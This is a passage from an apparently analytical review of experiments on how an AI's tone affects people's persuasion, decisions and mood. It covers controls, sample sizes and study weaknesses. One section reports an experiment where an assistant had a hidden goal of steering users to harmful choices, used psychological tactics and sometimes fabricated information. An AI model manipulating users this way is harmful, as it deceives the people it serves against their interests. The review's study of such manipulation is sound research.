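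To check whether the emotion had changed, Chen and Eger asked which text evoked stronger emotions in the reader, so they measured felt emotion, not perceived tone. Adding emotion worked in all five collections, but removing it worked less consistently. Removal lowered the emotion score by 0.36 to 0.70 in the parliamentary debates, but by only 0.12 on the debate website and 0.08 in the German arguments. In the German arguments, the "emotional" texts had scored below the "unemotional" ones to begin with.

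Three raters each compared the content of 50 rewrites with their originals and gave an average similarity of 4.5 out of 5. A 5 meant identical content and a 4 meant the same claims with minor differences, so many of the rewrites could have differed in minor ways. Such differences can matter, as two of the paper's examples show. In a speech about Ukraine, where emotion seemed to make the text more convincing, the original mentions "millions in donations" but the toned-down version has only "financial contributions". In a text about sharks, where emotion seemed to make it less convincing, the original argues that sharks can get cancer partly because scientists have found cases. The emotional version calls sharks majestic and misunderstood but omits the cases, which were the original's best evidence. In both examples, the less convincing version had also lost a fact, and checking the rewrite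 against a list of the original's facts would have caught the loss.

The study also had 11 language models make the same judgements. Their overall rates resembled people's, but on individual pairs they did little better than chance at predicting the majority view. Models can help write the texts for a tone experiment, but they are poor substitutes for human readers.

### What else changes with tone

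Length is the most obvious thing that changes along with tone. The neutral mortgage reply has 37 words, the warm one 46 and the anxious one 47. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra words didn't make it more accurate. They also varied length and expressed certainty separately, with three levels of each, and found that both affected people's confidence.

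Losing facts in a rewrite is a particular problem when a study measures opinions. In the first of the petition experiments, telling the model to rely on information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, though it had little effect on whether people signed. A warm rewrite that drops two facts may persuade less simply because those facts are missing.

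| What changes | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words can make an answer seem more reliable, as Steyvers and colleagues found | Add empty but neutral sentences to the shorter version, or vary length separately |
| Readability | Readers may understand one version better | Match sentence length and vocabulary, and quiz readers on the figures |
| Expressed confidence | A cheerful writer may sound more certain | Keep statements of certainty word for word, and ask how sure the writer seemed |
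| Hedging | "For now" hints at a forecast | Put every hedge on the fact list and keep it in both versions |
| Choice of facts | A version may lose evidence or gain a claim | Check both versions against the list, and count the claims |

Statistical adjustment is a fallback for differences that remain, but it can easily go wrong. The natural approach is to summarise each text as a long list of numbers and control for those, but a good enough summary also reveals the text's tone, leaving no comparable texts in different tones. Feldman and colleagues point out this problem and propose removing the information about tone from the summary before adjusting for the rest.

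How many of these controls a tester needs depends on which effect they want to measure. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates what it calls the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Optimism, for example, nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines an isolated effect, for which the rest of the language stays the same on average. An operator deciding whether to deploy a warm assistant needs the natural effect, including the effect of any extra words, but someone who wants to show that the warmth itself is to blame needs the isolated effect.

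### Separating emotion from conversation length

In conversations, people who express emotion also tend to write more. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) used three conditions to account for this in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They varied the user's emotion and measured the model's reply, so they didn't test how a model's tone affects people, but their design would also suit a study of that question.

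Simulated users announced rash plans, such as quitting a job to write full-time with 500 followers and $75 a month in income. In the "cold" condition, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the "neutral" condition, the user gave the same facts over several turns without emotion. The "distress" condition kept the same facts and number of turns but added burnout, loneliness or desperation. In every condition, the user then asked for approval and answered the model's reply with "Just tell me it'll be fine". Six commercial models each went through three scenarios in all three conditions six times, for a total of 324 conversations. A judge model scored how strongly the model in each conversation endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

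The averages were 12.2 for cold, 18.6 for neutral and 31.5 for distress. Emotion therefore added 12.9 points (95% interval 6.1 to 19.7). Spreading the facts over more turns added 6.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). However, that is about half the size of the emotion effect, so length may still have an effect.

| Model | Neutral | Distress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
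| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The increase was significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. Each average comes from only 18 conversations, but the interval for Opus (−8.1 to +1.6) excludes increases as large as the other models'. The measurement was also fairly reliable. A second judge from another company found an emotion effect of 13.9 points, and two human coders ranked a sample of replies much as the first judge had (a correlation of 0.70). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked robust in the first round of data, but Shin and colleagues found that many of the two models' replies were empty or cut short and collected them again.

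The score is less satisfactory, because it mixes tone with advice. One of its eight four-point items is "supportive tone", so a model that gave a distressed user exactly the same warnings in a much kinder voice could gain up to 12.5 points, almost the whole average effect. Scoring the warnings separately would show whether the advice changed. The added emotion also carries content. A user who says "I can only breathe when I write" has told the model something about their job and their health, and a good adviser might take it into account.

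### How many readers an experiment needs

Effects of tone are likely to be small, and small effects need large samples. For two equal groups, a 5% significance threshold (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 needs about 392 people per group and an effect of 0.1 about 1,568. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

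If about half of borrowers fix their rate, the standard deviation of the choice is 0.5, so these effects correspond to shifts of ten and five percentage points. Detecting a shift of one point takes about 39,200 people per group. Testing whether tone affects hurried borrowers more than unhurried ones also takes a large sample, about 784 people in each of four groups to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects.

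Testers need to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Chen and Eger excluded 38% of their crowdworkers for failing attention checks, and at that rate a tester would have to recruit about 632 people to keep 392. Asking people the same question before they read the reply can reduce the number needed. If their initial and final answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the initial answer roughly halves the sample needed.

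The same arithmetic helps interpret null results. The charity experiment recruited about 150 people per condition, enough to detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations. Its null result is good evidence against a large effect of advice, but the experiment would probably not have detected an effect of 0.1.

### The objection that tone and content are inseparable

Some words express a feeling and assert something at the same time. Calling a teacher "despotic" sounds angrier than calling them "strict", but it also accuses them of abusing their power. Philosophers call such words thick terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which condemns an act but applies only if the person put themselves before others. A parent who avoids a teacher described as "despotic" may therefore be responding sensibly to the accusation. If changing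 tone always required words like these, no experiment could change tone while keeping content fixed.

Much of tone doesn't depend on evaluative words. A greeting, an emoji or an exclamation mark adds very little to what a text claims, so a tester can ban evaluative words from the rewrites and use these to change the tone instead. The tone will then be milder than a real chatbot might use, so the effect will be smaller and harder to detect.

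Even punctuation can carry information, though, because a knowledgeable adviser's worried tone is some evidence that there is something to worry about. To find out whether the anxious reply implies a forecast, a tester can ask a separate group what the writer claimed about future interest rates. The borrowers' own estimates of how likely a rise is wouldn't settle this, because the affect heuristic predicts that a bad feeling alone will make the risk seem greater. If the separate group reports a forecast only in the anxious version, the rewrite has added content and needs another attempt. If no rewrite passes, the experiment can still measure the effect of an operator replacing one voice with the other, but it can't attribute that effect to feeling alone.

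## What experiments show about tone and decisions

Experiments that change an AI's tone while keeping its arguments roughly the same have found either small effects on people's decisions or none detectable with their sample sizes. Where tone did change opinions, it sometimes made the AI less persuasive. In other experiments, AI systems have shifted people's choices by 30 percentage points or more, but the content in those experiments changed along with the tone.

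### Tones that made the AI less persuasive

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) reports three experiments, on film recommendations, opinions about public issues and predictions of reoffending. Participants judged a set of items first unaided, then with an AI-written explanation in a neutral tone, and then with that explanation reworded by a language model in one of five randomly assigned tones. One group saw a neutral explanation again in the third round, so changes in its answers show how much judgments drift when people simply repeat the task.

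In the opinion experiment, 338 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with five propositions, one of which was that employers should be able to require vaccinations. The explanation always argued for the proposition. Tone affected how far people's agreement moved between the second and third ratings (F = 4.40, p = 0.002). The F value implies that tone accounted for about 5% of the variation in how far people moved.

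Most of this came from humour. People who read the humorous version moved away from the AI's position, and they differed significantly from those who read the neutral, formal or authoritative versions. No other tone differed significantly from neutral, so an operator who wanted agreement would have had no reason to change from a neutral tone.

The jokes may also have weakened the argument for some readers. The neutral text on student debt said that cancelling it "through forgiveness or bankruptcy" would let graduates contribute more effectively to the economy. The humorous text called cancellation "a financial spa day", left out forgiveness and bankruptcy, and said only that the economy might perk up.

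Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, controlled the arguments more tightly. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again. The assistant always used the same pre-written counterarguments and the same template: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing line. The warm version added emojis and a greeting that praised the question.

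The neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts by 11.5 points on average, and the warm one by 4.0. The gap was 7.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3) after adjustment for differences between participants. These figures come from the half of participants for whom the assistant did not tailor its answers to their background. The result was different for the other half, as described below.

Length can't explain the gap, since warm and neutral answers both averaged about 98 words. But the warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues added readability to their statistical model. Because the same edits changed both warmth and readability, the model can't separate their effects.

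If a friendly voice made the AI more persuasive, as in a simple version of the peripheral route, the result would have been the opposite. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that the praise made people suspect a sales pitch. Either explanation is plausible for a question about flood risk, but both remain guesses because the researchers did not ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative.

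Pushing persuasive style to an extreme does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The other three also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written neutrally, in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one propaganda-style example, a 28-year-old executive wields her degree "like a sword of triumph".

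Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that people would follow the AI more often as its explanations became more persuasive. Only neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than predictions alone did (p = 0.03). The increase with persuasive explanations was close to significant (p = 0.09), and the rate was lower with propaganda than with persuasive explanations. No difference between the three kinds of explanation was significant, so the results do not show that neutral explanations work better than propaganda.

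Two features of the design may have made the propaganda less persuasive. Participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right, and the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, so grand language would soon have lost credibility. The instruction also changed the content by asking for fallacies. The text about the executive calls her 28-hour work week "a strategic choice", which nothing in her record supports.

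### Opinions and decisions

A steering test is ultimately about what people choose. There the results are closer to zero, and also less precise.

In the film experiment, Okoso and colleagues asked 292 people how much they wanted to watch seven invented films, each with an AI-written advertisement. Tone had no significant overall effect (F = 1.60, p = 0.18). However, after the neutral round, 110 participants said the advertisements had not influenced their ratings. Most of them felt the advertisements told them too little, and some judged the films by genre alone. If they gave the reworded versions as little weight, tone could hardly have affected their ratings.

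In the prediction experiment, 215 people rated how likely real defendants were to reoffend within two years, on a scale from 1 to 10. Tone again had no detectable effect (F = 0.17, p = 0.95). The explanation came with the AI's own score for the defendant, which people could copy whatever they thought of the tone. Okoso and colleagues also measured only how far predictions moved, not in which direction, so a tone that made people harsher would have produced the same result as one that made them equally more lenient.

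This null result is weak evidence in any case, because the casual group had 35 people and the neutral group 59. An experiment with groups that small would probably miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect for persuasion research.

In all three experiments, the neutral version always came first, which is another weakness. By the third round, people had already judged each item twice, and many probably repeated their earlier answers. That would make the effect of tone look smaller than it is for someone reading a reply for the first time.

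The fixed order also made the change of tone easy to notice. Between the second and third rounds, participants had to write about how the explanations had affected their decisions. In the opinion experiment, at least 179 of the 338 then noticed the change, and 74 of those said it had affected their answers. The experiment therefore can't show how tone affects people who aren't looking for it. A study of that question should show each reader only one version.

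Yazan and colleagues showed each person only one version of the assistant, and found that the version had no detectable effect on the decision about the budget. Among people who had first approved it, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, 86 of 151 people switched after talking to a warm assistant and 80 of 140 after talking to a neutral one, or 57% in both cases.

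The match is limited evidence because the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 percentage points in either direction. This experiment could easily miss an effect the size of, say, a five-point shift in the borrower's choice of mortgage. A yes-or-no answer is also less sensitive than a 100-point scale, since someone can lose a few points of confidence in the experts without changing their vote. The votes also had no consequences because the city was fictional.

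Steering can also occur without changing average accuracy. In the experiment on AI predictions, explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right (p = 0.44). Yet an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions. Following the AI more often helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong, so the two effects can cancel out. Testers should record which option people chose as well as whether they chose well.

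Some evidence suggests that tone affects decisions when one person writes to another. Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, studied online negotiations in which an assistant advised people on the feeling their messages conveyed. In the last of three experiments, 408 recipients rated original and revised messages. Their stated willingness to make concessions differed significantly between the original and revised versions, as did their impressions of the sender. The experiment did not measure actual concessions, and senders who rewrite their own messages may change their arguments as well as their tone.

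In a negotiation, emotion can also be useful information. Hagedorn and Klinger cite research in which angry negotiators won larger concessions, while cheerful ones made a better impression but risked looking easy to exploit. A sensible buyer takes a seller's anger into account because the seller may be about to walk away. A chatbot that discusses mortgages in an anxious tone has no comparable stake in the deal, so the finding may not apply to it.

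### The same tone can push readers in opposite directions

An average effect near zero could mean that the tone affected nobody, or that it raised some people's scores and lowered others'. The film experiment contains hints of the second. One participant raised a score because the romantic advertisement used "richer and more expressive language", while another found the same tone "overdone" and lost interest.

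Age may explain part of this. The older the participants were, the more their film ratings rose after a formal advertisement (a correlation of 0.31) and the more they fell after a romantic one (−0.31). Age therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in each group.

Okoso and colleagues' conclusion that older users are more susceptible to tone goes beyond the evidence. The correlations show that older and younger people reacted differently, but not that older people reacted more strongly. A romantic advertisement, for example, could have raised younger people's ratings as much as it lowered older people's. In the opinion and prediction experiments, no correlation with age was significant. Tone interacted with gender for both films and predictions, but the follow-up comparisons that might have shown where the difference lay were not significant.

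What else the AI does can matter as much as who is reading. For half of the participants in the flood experiment, the assistant tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies. It announced this openly, with a line offering to explain the matter "based on your background", and then used analogies from that field. The counterarguments stayed the same. The average loss of confidence in the experts, in points out of 100, was:

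| | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Not tailored** | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| **Tailored** | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Warmth lowered the assistant's score by 7.5 points without tailoring and raised it by 3.8 points with tailoring. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was 11.3 points, or 11.7 after adjustment (95% interval 2.3 to 21.1).

The gain in the tailored half was not significant by itself, and the warm, tailored assistant was no more persuasive than the plain neutral one. Averaged over both halves, warmth had no significant effect (−1.9 points, p = 0.43). The experiment therefore supports the claim that warmth weakens persuasion, but only for an assistant that does not tailor its answers. This makes the finding less relevant to commercial chatbots, many of which now store details about their users and tailor replies to them.

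Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suited the warm assistant and jarred with the neutral one. Tailoring added 21 words to both assistants' answers, so length doesn't explain the difference. A mismatch of style is a reasonable explanation, since readers notice when a businesslike voice suddenly mentions their hobbies. But each of the four groups had only about 100 people, and the interaction's p-value was 0.014, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases an assistant's design, or a rule about assistants, on it.

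### Emotion and bad arguments

Tone could also affect decisions by making people worse at judging reasons, even if it does not make the reasons more appealing. Chen and colleagues tested this in their fallacy study with 200 short fallacious arguments of five common types, such as the claim that something must be true because many people believe it. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions by inserting loaded words, describing a vivid scene or adding an anecdote. For each argument, three people named the fallacy, or chose "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

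People were worse at identifying fallacies in the emotional versions of the arguments. Their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. They saw a fallacy in about 86% of the arguments, down from about 91%, a relative drop of 5.5%. The emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

These results are consistent with each other. People who saw no fallacy in an argument rated it roughly one standard deviation more convincing than people who saw one. If people see no fallacy in five more arguments out of every hundred, average convincingness should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the observed increase. This suggests that the emotion persuaded people mainly by making flaws harder to notice.

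However, the emotional rewriting may not have concealed the fallacies. The early check in which judges saw the wrong emotion in 74% of rewrites also found that rewriting raised the emotional appeal in 94% of cases and preserved the fallacy in 89%. In the other 11%, a reader who didn't find the original fallacy may have been right. Chen and colleagues then kept the models and methods that preserved the fallacies best, so this share should be lower in the main study. But the drop to be explained is only five percentage points, and even half the 11% failure rate could account for most of it.

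Some rewrites that kept the fallacy still changed what the argument claimed. One turned "people who don't like K-pop are racist" into a statement about people who hate it. Another supported a belief in the paranormal by citing a trip to a haunted hotel that had "captured some compelling evidence". This anecdote is weak evidence that the original argument did not have.

Because every argument in the study was fallacious, the results can't show whether emotional writing worsens people's judgement or makes them readier to accept any argument. In the second case, people would miss more fallacies but also wrongly reject fewer sound arguments, which could be tested by adding sound arguments to the set. The arguments were also textbook examples, which people rated 1.67 out of 5 for convincingness on average, so the study is weak evidence about the better-disguised fallacies that mislead people in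 practice.

People's performance was strongly related to the emotion they felt. Their F1 score was 0.28 when they reported fear, 0.34 for sadness, 0.44 for no emotion and 0.53 for enjoyment. These results don't show that fear caused the errors, or that an anxious chatbot would cause more of them, because Chen and colleagues randomised the wording of the arguments, not the readers' feelings. Readers who fail to see through an alarming argument have more reason to fear what it says, so the errors could equally have caused the fear.

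### Experiments that change the content too

The largest effects come from experiments that gave the AI an aim and left it free to choose its methods. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical choices with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral version of the assistant tried to benefit the user. A manipulative version secretly earned 100 points if the user picked a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same secret goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

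People who talked to the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful product in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, with no explanation for the difference. For personal problems, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. With the list of tactics, the manipulative assistant's rates were no higher, at 59.6% for products and 41.5% for personal problems.

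Tone was probably part of the method. The assistant with the list used inducing pleasure as its most common tactic, in 30% of replies about products and 46% of those about personal problems. It rarely used guilt trips, which appeared in 2% and 5% of those replies, respectively. But it also steered users away from the good option and sometimes fabricated information. Recommending a worse product and hiding its drawbacks would change people's choices whatever the assistant's tone.

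The assistant without the list of tactics could still flatter and reassure people freely, so the fact that the list didn't help doesn't show that manner hardly matters once an AI has a goal. A more informative test would be to rewrite the manipulative replies in a flat voice, with every claim intact, and measure how much of the effect remains.

The experiment provides better evidence about what people notice. About 87% of those who discussed products with the manipulative assistant called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether the assistant seemed to have a hidden motive, but some participants raised the possibility themselves. For product choices, 13% did so with the manipulative assistant and 29% with the one that had the list of tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The tactics seem to have made the assistant's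 manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective, at least for product choices. These percentages are a lower limit on suspicion, since people may have had doubts and not mentioned them.

AI summaries can influence users without a hidden goal or a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people that used mock search pages on four debated health topics. Compared with a page that had no summary, a summary of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and a summary of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Placing the summary at the top of the page slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes. A list of harms may well sound more worried than a list of benefits, but it also contains different facts, which anyone who knew nothing about the topic would have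 good reason to respond to.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products and reversed the judgements, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow. They kept the structure and most of the wording, which makes the study nearly the reverse of a tone experiment. The 278 participants rated each product from 1 to 5 before and after seeing a summary. When the summary came before the customers' own reviews, the average shift, estimated with a statistical model, was about 1.5 points for a negative summary and 0.3 for a positive one. Part of this difference may arise because participants had already read the seller's description, which left more room for their ratings to fall than to rise.

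So reversing a few facts in a bland paragraph can move people by more than a point on a five-point scale. Even a small factual error in a rewrite could hide a real effect of tone. Wang and colleagues also report that people ranked the customers' reviews as more helpful than the summaries, although the summaries sometimes shifted their ratings more. They take this as a sign that people underestimate the summaries' influence. They may be right, but someone can find a review more helpful and still know that the summary changed their mind.

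In political persuasion, the amount of information seems to matter more than how it is delivered. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. As Yazan and colleagues summarise it, information-dense arguments from language models were more persuasive to its 77,000 participants, and tailoring arguments to the recipient did not help. But a reply full of facts probably also sounds more serious than a chatty one, so varying density doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the serious tone.

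### What could reconcile the results

| Study | People | What changed | Main result | Problem as a test of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okoso and colleagues, films | 292 | Tone of advertisements | No overall effect | Many people said the neutral advertisements had not influenced them |
| Okoso and colleagues, opinions | 338 | Tone of arguments | Humour reduced agreement | Neutral always came first, and jokes displaced claims |
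| Okoso and colleagues, reoffending | 215 | Tone of explanations | No effect on predictions | Small groups, and the AI's score was visible |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Greetings, praise and emojis; tailoring | Warmth weakened untailored arguments; no detectable effect on decisions | Readability changed too |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 per argument | Emotional wording of fallacies | People missed more fallacies | Some fallacies did not survive, and there were no sound arguments |
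| Marusich and colleagues | 320 | Persuasive style | No effect on accuracy; neutral explanations increased reliance | The propaganda added claims and fallacies |
| Hagedorn and Klinger | 408 | Tone of negotiators' messages | Willingness to concede differed | Senders may have changed their arguments |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 | The assistant's goal and tactics | Many more harmful choices | The advice changed |
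| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | Stance and position of summaries | Attitudes followed the summary | The facts changed |
| Wang and colleagues | 278 | Judgements in summaries | Negative summaries had more effect | The facts changed |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 77,000 | Density of information, among other things | Denser arguments persuaded more | The number of claims changed |

The results may be mixed because readers treat tone as evidence about the writer. A joke about vaccination suggests that the writer isn't taking the question seriously, and emojis in a discussion of flood risk might do the same. A joke in a film advertisement doesn't, and film ratings tended to rise in the humorous group, though not significantly. If this is right, a tone helps when it suits the task and hurts when it doesn't. That would also fit Chen and Eger's finding that emotion more often helped arguments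 in parliamentary debates and more often hurt them in short factual disputes.

The influence of tone could also depend on how unsure people are. Yazan and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were unsure. In the flood experiment, a wrong decision had no consequences for participants, so they had little reason to worry about being unsure. A borrower choosing a mortgage has much more reason to worry, so warmth or anxiety might have more influence there than in any of these studies.

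Some of the positive results are probably due to chance and will disappear when the experiments are repeated. Several have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and the studies tested many combinations of tones, outcomes and types of reader.

A single experiment could test the first explanation against chance. Some people would face a task where warmth seems fitting, and others a task where it seems out of place. Each person would read either a warm or a neutral reply, with the same list of facts in both versions, and then make a choice with real consequences. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a ten-point difference between the two effects of warmth would take about 3,136 people, nearly eight times as many as in the flood experiment. If warmth raised the share who followed the advice where it seemed fitting and lowered it where it seemed out of place, fit would be the better explanation.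 If it did neither, the earlier reversals were more likely to be noise.

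## What experiments show about tone and users' moods

Conversations with warm, upbeat chatbots can leave people feeling better, at least for a few minutes. It is unclear how much of this is due to tone, because the experiments changed both what the chatbot said and how it said it. It also matters whether a study measured mood (how people feel now), attachment (how far they come to rely on a chatbot or prefer it to people) or choices, because a chatbot could cheer up a borrower without changing which mortgage they choose.

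### Two experiments from 2014

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that reduced the number of positive or negative posts in their news feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

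Kramer and colleagues concluded that people had taken on their friends' emotions without being aware of it. But they measured emotion by what people posted, and someone who sees little good news from friends may hold back their own without feeling any worse. Hiding a friend's cheerful post also hides the news in it, so the experiment changed content as well as tone.

The experiment is better known for the dispute over consent. The journal editorial *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes a public outcry. PNAS, which had published the paper, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that acknowledged questions about informed consent and whether users had a chance to opt out. Anyone who tests tone on a live product without telling users will face the same questions.

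In an experiment by Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues (2014), reported in *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots*, 91 people each chatted for seven minutes with a positive, a negative and a neutral version of a chatbot, in varying order. Of the seven ratings participants gave afterwards, their ratings of positive and negative change in their own emotions differed most between the versions. Participants also used more anger-related words with the negative chatbot, though they wrote about as much to each version.

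These effects were much larger than Facebook's, but the chatbot versions differed in far more than voice. The positive chatbot supported users and looked for common ground, while the negative one picked arguments. Participants had also read the rating questions before the first chat, so they knew the researchers were interested in emotional change, and some may have reported the change that seemed expected.

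### Happiness after talking to a chatbot

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared 334 people who talked to a GPT-4 chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries. The topics ranged from gratitude to depression and hurt feelings. Each chatbot user had three conversations of about five minutes on randomly chosen topics, and each journal writer spent about a minute on every topic. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. The chatbot's hidden instructions told it to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help users explore their emotions.

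People were happier after the chatbot conversation than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest for the most negative topics. A regression in the paper's supplement, which adjusts for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, implies practically no gap for gratitude and a gap of about 18 points for hurt feelings.

The 18-point gap is large, but some of it may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Participants did not rate their happiness just before each topic, so the gap could mean that the chatbot cheered people up or that journaling made them sadder. Journal writers rated their happiness after a minute with a painful memory, while chatbot users had about five minutes for the feeling to fade. The paper also doesn't describe random assignment between the two groups, which differed in average age (45 for the chatbot users and 37 for the journal writers)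 and in the proportion of women (43% and 62%). But the chatbot users' first messages closely resembled the journal entries in length and sentiment, which suggests that the groups approached the topics similarly.

Even if the chatbot caused the whole gap, the effect would be that of a supportive conversation, including its questions and suggestions. To isolate tone, the study would have needed a second chatbot that asked the same questions in a flat tone.

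The benefit is still worth taking seriously. Someone who feels less miserable after describing a bad week has gained something, whichever part of the conversation helped. Heffner and colleagues also cite evidence that older, hand-written therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Such comfort need not be covert, since a user who asks for it knows why the chatbot sounds warm. But it would be harder to defend lifting a user's mood just before offering to sell them something. Heffner and colleagues raise a different worry, that a chatbot which keeps steering towards the positive may distract people from problems they need to work through.

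### Whether the chatbot's sentiment moves the user's

Heffner and colleagues also had GPT-4 score every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot partly mirrored its users but was more positive than they were in 90% of cases. The paper's regression predicts that a user whose messages averaged 3 would get replies averaging about 5.7, and a user whose messages averaged 7 would get about 8.0. Users' messages became more positive over the course of conversations about negative topics.

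To find out who was following whom, the researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each party's sentiment from both parties' previous messages. For the user, the model is:

next user score = a + 0.21 × previous user score + 0.35 × previous chatbot score

Suppose two users have each just written a message that scores 3. The chatbot's reply to the first scores 4 and its reply to the second scores 8. If the constant a is 2 (an invented value) and the coefficients are in points on the ten-point scale, the predictions for the users' next messages are:

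- first user: 2 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 = 4.03
- second user: 2 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.35 × 8 = 5.43

The users' own previous scores are the same, so the entire 1.4-point difference comes from the four-point difference between the replies. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next score, with a coefficient of 0.18 for its own previous score and 0.35 for the user's. The user's and the chatbot's sentiment therefore seem to influence each other equally.

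The equation includes the user's previous score to rule out the possibility that cheerful users simply get cheerful replies and then stay cheerful. But one number can't capture everything in a message. Suppose two users have each fallen out with a friend, and the second adds that the friend has since phoned. GPT-4 might give both messages a 3, while the chatbot responds to the phone call with a much happier reply. If the second user's next message is also happier, the equation would count the change as an effect of the chatbot's reply, even though the phone call may be the reason and the user might have written the same thing after a flat reply.

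This is a risk because GPT-4 scored each message on its own, while the chatbot could draw on the whole conversation, so its reply may reflect aspects of the user's mood that the user's score misses. The outcome is also limited because it is the sentiment of what people wrote, which can rise out of politeness. A causal test would randomly choose the tone of a reply partway through the conversation, keep its content fixed, and measure whether the user's next message and final happiness changed.

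A second model in the paper links the messages to happiness. It subtracts the neutral score of 5 from the score of the user's first message, then subtracts the first message's score from that of each later message. A user who starts at 2 and finishes at 6 has a first value of −3 and a last value of +4. Higher values of both went with greater happiness, so the model predicts that this user will feel better than one who started at 2 and stayed there. Its typical error was about 23 points on the 100-point happiness scale. The model uses only the users' own messages, so it shows that people who end up writing more cheerfully tend to feel happier, but not what cheered them up.

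### A month with ChatGPT

We can learn little about attachment from a mood lift that lasts five minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the final analysis included 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

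After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The coefficients for dependence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. These advantages shrank among people who used the chatbot longer each day. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

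It is tempting to read the voice results as evidence that an expressive tone is harmless or even protective, but they say little about written tone:

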